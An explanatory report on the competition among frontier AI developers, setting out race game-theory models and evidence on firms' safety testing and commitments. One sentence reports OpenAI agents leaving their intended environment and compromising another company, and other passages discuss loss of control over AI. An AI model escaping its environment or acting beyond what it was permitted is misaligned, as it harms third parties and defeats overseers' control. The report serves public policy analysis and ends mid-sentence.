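# The case for public and expert scrutiny of the race to build powerful AI

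## What is the race to build powerful AI, and what is the case for scrutinising it?

The race to build powerful AI is the competition among a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, to develop AI systems that match or exceed human abilities at most kinds of mental work. The US and Chinese governments also compete, though mostly through funding, purchasing and rules rather than by building the most advanced systems themselves. Many researchers and campaigners, and some of the companies' leaders, believe that this competition endangers everyone. Many of them therefore conclude that the public and independent experts should examine the race openly. Some also want outsiders to have the power to slow or stop it.

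### Who is competing, and for what

The term "frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. Three American companies have led the field: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind develops Gemini. Meta and SpaceX (the maker of Grok) also build models but have won fewer customers. Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

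Observers disagree about who is ahead. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argued that the real contest is now between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic had just raised $107 billion in its stock-market debut and an accompanying private sale, while OpenAI's heavy losses would make it hard to do the same. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter published a week earlier, described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which had equal scores for model ability and valuations of about $1.2 trillion each. The argument about risk depends less on who leads than on how close the competitors are, because a developer with no close rival can wait without being overtaken.

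Companies are racing partly for ordinary rewards. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, listed money, prestige and market power. These reinforce one another because in frontier AI, as Pejic observed, money often buys better models directly, and better models attract customers and investors. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, added talent and achieving human-level AI itself, and remarked that the competitors do not like to call it a race in public.

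A developer may also have a less selfish reason to want to be first, if it sincerely believes that the world will be safer if it gets there before a more careless rival. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the lasting good of humanity. But several developers can each believe at the same time that the others are the more careless ones.

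Governments expect economic strength, military advantage and influence abroad from powerful AI. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States funds AI research for both military and economic purposes. The commercial and national contests overlap. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using answers from its model Claude to train their own models, and warned that foreign laboratories could use the copied abilities for military purposes without the safeguards.

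### The basic concepts

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. There is no agreed test for it, so informed people can disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The distinction matters because people can supervise a system about as capable as they are by checking its work, but this gets harder as the work becomes too advanced for them to follow.

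*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims and values its developers or society intend. The usual worry is that a system will pursue a badly specified goal, not that it will rebel. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the computer scientist Anca Dragan said that robots will try to optimise whatever people tell them to, so people had better specify the world they actually want. For example, a hospital scheduling system told only to shorten the waiting list could do so by refusing referrals.

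*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. An ordinary malfunction does not qualify, because someone can switch the faulty system off. Misuse, in which a person directs an AI to do harm, is a separate and serious danger that can occur without any failure of alignment.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. Each generation could then speed up the development of the next, and a lead of a few months might grow into one that no competitor could close. Much of the race's intensity comes from this possibility. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

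In this report, *racing* means developing AI faster, or with less caution, than a developer would choose if its rivals were not close. Competition by itself is not racing, since two companies can compete hard on price, or even on safety, without either cutting a test short.

### Whose scrutiny, and how much

Scrutiny here means examination by experts and the public outside the organisations developing AI. Experts with access to a system and the skill to test it can find out how it behaves, whether a safeguard works and how likely a given accident is. The public can decide how much risk is acceptable, in exchange for what, and who should bear it, which no test can settle. If an evaluator estimates a one per cent chance of disaster, for example, the public can decide whether to accept that risk but needs experts to check the estimate.

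Demands for scrutiny also differ in strength. The mildest is for *discussion* of the race and its risks among journalists, academics, legislators and citizens. A stronger demand is for *disclosure*, which would require developers to give information such as test results or accident reports to the public or to a regulator. The strongest is for a *power to decide*, which would let somebody outside the company delay or forbid the training or release of a system. The White House plan that Siegler described in August 2026, to vet frontier models before their wide release, would fall into this last group if a model could be refused release. Much confusion in the debate comes from failing to keep these demands separate. Evidence that easily justifies public discussion may fall well short of justifying a ban, since a ban can also deprive people of the technology's benefits.

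### How the demand developed

Early appeals were addressed to researchers. In January 2015, leading figures in the field signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is mild. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and does not mention a race. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the three founders of DeepMind.

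Racing came up two years later, at a January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, where researchers and industry leaders discussed draft principles in small groups and then voted on each version. They kept 23, each with the support of at least 90% of participants. Under the fifth principle in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), teams that build AI should work together so that none of them resorts to "corner-cutting on safety standards" to win a race. This is a promise among developers, with no inspections or penalties. Susan Craw, an AI professor whom Conn interviewed that summer, thought the principle would be "quite difficult to police" except through people accepting it. The computer scientist Dan Weld, who signed the principles, did not share the underlying worry and called talk of imminent superhuman AI a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses.

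In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It described an "out-of-control race" and called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

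The letter calls for both expert and public scrutiny, and it makes the demand in its strongest form. The expert scrutiny would come through audits. To make the case for public scrutiny, the letter lists questions, including whether to automate away all jobs and whether to risk losing control of civilisation, and then says, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the AI company Stability AI. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the textbook author Stuart Russell also signed. The total later passed 30,000, though the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that pranksters had added false names at the start and that not all genuine signatories agreed with every point. Interviews with 37 signatories later found that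 many had neither expected nor wanted a pause. They had hoped to hurry regulators along, get the public to pay attention and give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

No pause followed the letter. Six months later, its organiser, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping, and that he had never expected the letter to halt them. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, noted that companies and consumers had instead adopted AI faster. The institute now asked for disclosure, a more modest demand than a pause. With its *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), it issued a list of questions about risks and safeguards for the companies to answer.

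Governments did more than the companies. Aguirre (2024) reports in *The Pause Letter* that, in the year after the letter, a US executive order directed developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries issued a declaration at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. Aguirre, who directs the institute, still judged the most powerful systems "largely ungoverned". It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since GPT-4 and ChatGPT would have alarmed legislators anyway.

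The last and shortest of the early appeals was a single sentence published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023. The sentence, reproduced in the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and another founder of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton. No leader from Meta signed. The statement commits its signatories to no specific action. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to "open up discussion". Critics such as the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru objected that some of those giving the warning had invested billions in the technology. Even so,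 after the statement nobody could dismiss the extreme risks as something only outsiders believed in. Later campaigners have asked for much more, as in the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it has broad scientific backing and strong public support.

### The argument in six premises

Put together from these appeals and from more recent writing, the case for scrutiny runs as follows.

1. Competition makes developers take more risk than they otherwise would.
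2. Developers are in fact taking more risk.
3. AI is progressing fast enough to make the matter urgent.
4. The risk falls on people who have no part in the decision.
5. Developers are poor judges of their own safety.
6. The present debate does not correct these problems.

Therefore the race needs open scrutiny by the public and by independent experts.

The first premise is about incentives and the second is about conduct, and a person can accept one without the other. The psychologist Joshua Greene described the incentive when he told Conn that a developer that cuts corners on safety raises the probability of harm to the public in order to raise the probability of a private gain. But in the same article, John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE thought that companies that take standards seriously would find ways to earn trust and make better products. If Havens is right, competition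 could reward caution. Deciding between the two views requires evidence about what companies have done.

Speed matters because societies usually learn to govern a technology after it has hurt someone. That works if the early accidents are small and there is time between them. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic had told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. If progress were slow, the ordinary work of courts, regulators and newspapers might be enough, even if the other premises were all true.

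The premises about consent and self-judgement support different remedies. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objected that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. That would be a reason for public scrutiny even if the developers' safety work were excellent. Anthropic has gone to unusual lengths over its governance, but few people control its decisions. According to Anthropic, its seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The public elects neither the co-founders nor the trust's members. However, nearly every technology, including cars, imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it, so the objection has force only if the possible harm is unusually large or hard to reverse.

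By contrast, developers' poor judgement of their own safety is a reason for expert scrutiny. It need not mean that they are dishonest. Ortutay counted 93 pages on risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that wanted only to hide the danger would not have written this. But securities law requires companies to warn investors about threats to their money, which is different from showing the public that a system is safe, and Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down quite a lot. The claim about the present debate is the hardest to assess, because insiders' warnings drew wide public attention in September 2026, but it is unclear whether that attention will change what the companies do.

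The list omits the assumption that scrutiny would make things better, which the two main objections dispute. One is that openness can itself do harm. A published account of a system's dangerous abilities or weaknesses informs attackers as well as regulators (an "information hazard"), and technical details that reassure the public may help a competitor catch up. This objection is strongest against public disclosure and weakest against disclosure to a small number of trusted examiners.

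The other objection is that rivals will not slow down. "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you," Musk said in remarks that Conn quoted in 2017. Bill Gates declined to sign the pause letter, arguing that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. This objection counts most against a power to decide, since a country that restrains its own developers may hand the lead to another. The companies also take this position. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators by itself, but will join in "pacing" (deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up) only if the rest of the industry does.

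## Why would competition make developers take more risk?

If the first premise is right, a developer with close rivals will take more risk than it would without them, even if none of its staff are careless. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of how this could happen. These models can show what must be true for the premise to hold, but not that any company has behaved this way.

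### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are competing to build the same AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. (The numbers here are illustrative.) A disaster wipes out the prize, and each firm also loses an amount L, whichever of them caused it. Each firm can work carefully or hurry.

If both developers are careful, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 5%. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 15%. If both hurry, each again wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

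Let L be 100. When both firms are careful, each has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and then an even chance of the prize, which is worth 47.5 on average. Subtracting a 5% chance of losing 100 leaves 42.5. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs:

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 42.5, B gets 42.5 | A gets 2, B gets 53 |
| **Firm A hurries** | A gets 53, B gets 2 | A gets 12.5, B gets 12.5 |

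If firm B is careful, firm A gets 53 by hurrying and 42.5 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 12.5 by hurrying and 2 by being careful. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hurry and each gets 12.5, when each would have had 42.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Neither firm has made a mistake or wanted a disaster, but together they have made one five times as likely. A mutual promise to be careful would not help much, since either firm could gain 10.5 by breaking it.

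The result depends on L, what a firm loses in a disaster. Leaving L aside, hurrying raises a firm's expected payoff by 20.5, whatever its rival does. It also raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by a tenth of L. Once L exceeds 205, a little more than twice the prize, caution is the better choice for a purely self-interested firm.

However, L covers only the firm's own losses. Suppose a disaster would also cause losses of 10,000 to people outside the two firms. Those people's expected loss rises from 500 to 2,500 when both firms hurry, but none of it appears in the table.

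A firm's choice also depends on what its managers believe. If A's managers thought that hurrying raised the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, they would choose caution against a careful rival only if L exceeded 2,770. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the managers too, which ought to make L very large. But managers who think such a disaster very unlikely, or who expect somebody else to cause it anyway, may still hurry.

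### Skill, enmity and the number of teams

The best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the present race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team receives a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins, so precautions lower a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

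A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Skimping on safety can raise a team's competitive score by at most 1, so it often decides the race when *µ* is small but seldom when *µ* is large.

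In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s × e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse/µ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and the cut makes each of those wins riskier by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε/n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s = µ/(en)*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ/(en)*, or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*.

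When the weight of skill (*µ*) and the enmity between teams (*e*) both equal 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Either halving the enmity or doubling the weight of skill removes the danger for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team wins less often and so gives less weight to the danger of its own victory, while the advantage from skimping on safety stays the same.

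More teams do not always increase the danger, though. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. (What the teams know about one another also affects the danger directly, which matters for the debate about openness.)

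The model leaves out a good deal. It has each team set its level of safety once, so a team cannot become more careful if it sees something alarming halfway through. It counts only the winner's precautions, although a company in third place can also cause an accident. It also assumes from the start that skimping on safety helps a team win.

### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, shifting resources from safety to speed brings AGI sooner and improves a firm's chance of reaching it first, but raises the risk of "doom".

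In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms raises the risk. Each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Dziuda said in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where two of the three economists work, that this result challenges the assumption that more competition produces better outcomes. Competition still has its usual benefits for customers, but it also rewards cutting corners when being first brings an enormous prize.

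There is also a critical number of firms above which the arrival of AGI changes from an expected gain for each firm to an expected loss. Firms race even above that number, because a firm that drops out would still suffer in a disaster. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that five firms face a 30% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100, and otherwise have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100. Each firm has an expected loss of 16, so all five would prefer that nobody raced. But if one firm withdrew and the risk fell only to 28%, that firm's expected loss would be 28, so it does better to stay in.

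This may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. A firm in this position could sincerely want a rule that slowed everyone down and still race until there was one. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a company can support regulation out of self-interest, because a common rule relieves it of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms use some of them for safety. Above the critical number of firms, they make AGI more dangerous. So a government that restricted computing power could reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. Whether the present industry is above the critical number depends partly on how likely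 disaster is, and experts disagree about that.

### Why everyone matches the most reckless

Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier studied why people act recklessly even when they fear a disaster far more than they want to win. That paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, begins with the wartime race for the atomic bomb. Physicists on the American project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn called such precision "pure fantasy", since the real question was whether the physicists were using the right theory.

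In his model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Past some unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, so the player is more likely to win a prize if there is no catastrophe. Whether there is a catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

A player who is more careful than the most reckless one therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer. So every player loosens its restrictions to the same level, even if some care much less about winning. The player who wants the prize most determines how low that level can go. In the model all the players agree about the odds, but if they disagreed, the most optimistic one would probably have a similar influence. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, because no single player can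 reduce the danger by holding back.

A safer equilibrium may also exist, depending on how decisive a small advantage is. In one of Polborn's examples, the most eager player values the prize only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. Even in the safest equilibrium, his formula gives two rivals a 7% chance of catastrophe when a slight advantage helps moderately. When a slight advantage nearly settles the contest, the chance is 42%, and each player accepts that risk for an even chance at the prize.

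Polborn also found that two rivals are usually the worst case. With five players, the 42% falls to 32%, because the danger depends on a single player and a small step towards recklessness is less likely to beat four opponents than one. He and his co-authors later found the opposite about fragmentation, using a model in which more firms share a fixed pool of resources and each moves its share towards speed. So economic theory gives no general answer on whether five AI companies are more dangerous than two. In both models, though, rivalry is more dangerous than a single developer.

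The matching result is weaker if recklessness costs money. Polborn noted that players who care much less about winning might then stop short of the most reckless level. This matters because training a frontier model is expensive. But many dangerous shortcuts, such as ending a test early, save money.

### How much does being first matter?

A firm in a race has two reasons to go too fast. It wants to take the prize from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the two. Its model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value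 of all three.

| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but an early lead matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| They race, but an early lead matters twice as much | 15 months | 81% |
| An early lead does not help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule maximises their joint profits | 69 months | 6% |

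Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and then chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at that speed, so these figures are inputs to the model rather than findings. The comparison between the rows is still informative. The common rule in the last row serves only the laboratories' own interests, yet it is almost four times slower than the race. When Gan kept the prize but made each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe fell to 33%. Either force alone produces a much slower race than the two together.

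Racing is less tempting if an early lead soon disappears. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views on whether a lead in AGI would last. One is that AGI will spread as earlier technologies did, because rivals can invest and imitate. The other is that AGI may differ from those technologies in ways that make a lead permanent. Anthropic's complaint about Chinese developers copying Claude suggests that imitation can be quick, while the prospect of recursive self-improvement suggests that a lead could last. The first premise depends on what companies *expect*, because executives who wrongly believed that the winner would take everything would race just as hard as if it were true.

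### Does caution always cost speed?

All these models assume some trade-off between safety and winning. There often is one, because testing takes time and researchers who study an AI system's failures are not making the next system more capable. But some safety work also improves the product. An AI system that reliably does what its user intended is both safer and more useful, so companies would pay for that kind of safety without any outside pressure.

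A race can cancel part of the benefit of better safety research. Gan considered what would happen if safety research became 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their old speed, but it would fall only to 66% because they would respond by putting more computing power into capability research. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, would reduce the chance more, to 54%, even though the laboratories would again speed up.

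In Gan's model, delay helps only because researchers learn more about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would just expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow it down. The case against racing therefore depends on someone using the extra time well.

### Do customers and the courts reward caution?

In the two-firm game, hurrying would lose its advantage if customers, employees or regulators made being careful worth an extra 10.5, only about a tenth of the prize. A fine of the same size for hurrying would have the same effect.

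Customers probably reward some kinds of caution. A bank has good reason to pay more for a system that does not leak its records, but much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm strangers. It would also find that reduction in risk hard to verify. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, concluded that AI companies' different ways of making money could either raise or lower demand for safety and security. Some users dislike caution. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on AI development at the end of November 2026, many of the replies were hostile, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Its title quotes a user who hoped that Google would crush them both. Angry replies are a poor sample of paying customers' views, but they give the companies no reason to expect gratitude for proposing limits.

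Legal liability raises L. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm with no rivals should sometimes pay for only part of the harm its product causes. If customers gain three times as much from a safe product as the firm earns in profit, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back products that were worth releasing.

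With two firms, the right liability rule is no longer enough. Choi and colleagues let each firm either release its AI immediately or test it privately first. An early release wins a larger share of the market, so both may release too soon even when they would earn more in total by waiting. One firm's release can also make the other more eager to release, which the economists compare to the "fear of missing out". This is more likely when the two systems are similar, because if one is safe, the other usually is too, and being early is worth more when both products succeed.

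But in the same model, rivalry can also make firms slower than they should be. If private testing reveals little and the systems are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to release first and learn from what happens. For a given early-release advantage, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from rushing, to waiting too long for one another, to holding back whether or not they are competing.

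Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one would cost it nothing more. An accident that damages a developer directly can have a quicker effect than liability. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents left their intended environment and compromised another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

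### When companies slow down unaided

The two-firm game has one tipping point, at L = 205. A forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers see the same dependence by using sliders to set their own probability of doom. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a more complicated result in a model where firms can watch each other and change speed at any time.

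In one model, two firms improve their AI while knowledge of safety advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can race, pause or keep pace with safety knowledge.

When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome, because the firms would gain too little from slowing down even if they did it together. When the danger is high, it is not stable for both to race, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, both racing and slowing down are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If the rival instead slows down once it has caught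 up, both stay safe permanently and are better off. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms make slowing down easier to sustain, while hiding new capabilities from rivals makes it harder.

This is the most serious theoretical challenge to the first premise. A real danger can be enough to make firms cautious without government intervention, but only if it threatens the firms themselves. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that firms count only their own lost profits, so "low danger" in their model could still mean a great deal of harm to everyone else.

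### Can there be a race to the top?

In a "race to the top", companies try to outdo one another on safety. This happens only if caution brings a company benefits such as customers, recruits or goodwill, or if rivals copy it for fear of looking careless. Anthropic has long used the idea to justify building frontier AI at all. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the idea again in October 2026. As one example, he said that the company had held back its model Mythos for four months.

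Rivals do sometimes respond to each other on safety. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. It would also try a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Within hours, OpenAI published two safety principles for the whole industry, a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. But 凤凰网 also reported that OpenAI had released a new safety framework twelve days earlier, and that Anthropic acknowledged OpenAI's risk assessments from the summer. It is hard to tell who was following whom, or whether both were responding to the same public alarm.

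Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on everyone, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days by itself. That gap fits the dilemma, because a company that expected its rivals to follow would have less reason to fall so far short of its own recommendation.

Economists disagree about how rivals would respond if one developer became more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint leads rivals to slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory would keep without winning it. Otherwise they speed up.

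Critics object that a company has to stay near the front to lead a race to the top, which gives it a reason to race. Shaya Zarkesh, who ran Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, published an open letter on 1 December arguing that this had happened at Anthropic. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's belief that only it will take the right precautions has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) likewise accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

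Amodei (2026) replies, in effect, that the danger depends on how developers build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A more careful company at the front could therefore do some good even if it also made the race faster, and no model of the race shows which effect is larger. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a company could be the best of the available alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Competition on safety gives a company a reason to be safer than its rivals, but if they are all taking large risks, the safest of them may still be dangerous.

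## Have AI companies given up caution to keep pace with rivals?

The second premise of the case for scrutiny is that developers are taking more risk. To attribute this to racing, one must show that a company became less careful and that it did so because of its rivals. Companies publish many of their safety rules, so outsiders can often see what changed. Motives are harder to establish, and most of the evidence about them comes from what companies and their staff have chosen to say.

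### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said testers had just days to assess a model, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that report. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had days to assess o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the hurry "reckless", and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

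All three accounts rest on the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. Eight sources is a lot for a story like this, but testers can speak with more authority about their own deadlines than about why managers set them.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a technical reason for faster testing. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives". A shorter test isn't necessarily worse if a computer can do in an afternoon what used to take specialists weeks.

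This explanation doesn't rule out competition as a cause, though. A company that can improve a model every month could still release new versions only twice a year. If OpenAI releases improvements quickly because its rivals do, competition has indirectly shortened the tests.

The same update removed persuasion, including the use of AI for political manipulation, from the risks that OpenAI's safety framework covers. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. Critics may reasonably call this a loss of caution, but nothing in OpenAI's explanation connects it to rivals.

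In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its main rounds of testing from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late and found that the extra time produced better work. The longer interval gives testers more time, but it also lets a model change for longer before anyone fully tests it. Neither this change nor OpenAI's shortening of a testing period is enough on its own to show carelessness.

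### Permission to respond to a careless rival

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

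The argument for this clause is about *marginal risk*, the danger a system adds to what already exists. If a rival's unguarded model already helped anyone with a dangerous task, refusing the same request in ChatGPT would prevent less harm, because the person could go elsewhere. Even without the clause, OpenAI's internal safety committee considers other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

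The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. If a careless company's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests, a company whose safeguards stop 95% could drop to 55% and still be the more protective of the two. A third company could then compare itself with both. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The result would resemble Polborn's model, in which the most reckless player sets the level for everyone.

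The clause is clear evidence that OpenAI's caution depends partly on what its rivals do. It is much weaker evidence of racing, because OpenAI's stated reason is that safeguards may achieve less, and it doesn't mention losing customers or falling behind. The clause permits weaker safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

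### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first safety framework, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this framework with one that has no such commitment.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote to the commitment. The 2023 version of the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

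Anthropic kept its existing protections when it dropped the commitment, including the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But stronger measures it had once presented as its own future obligations, such as security good enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

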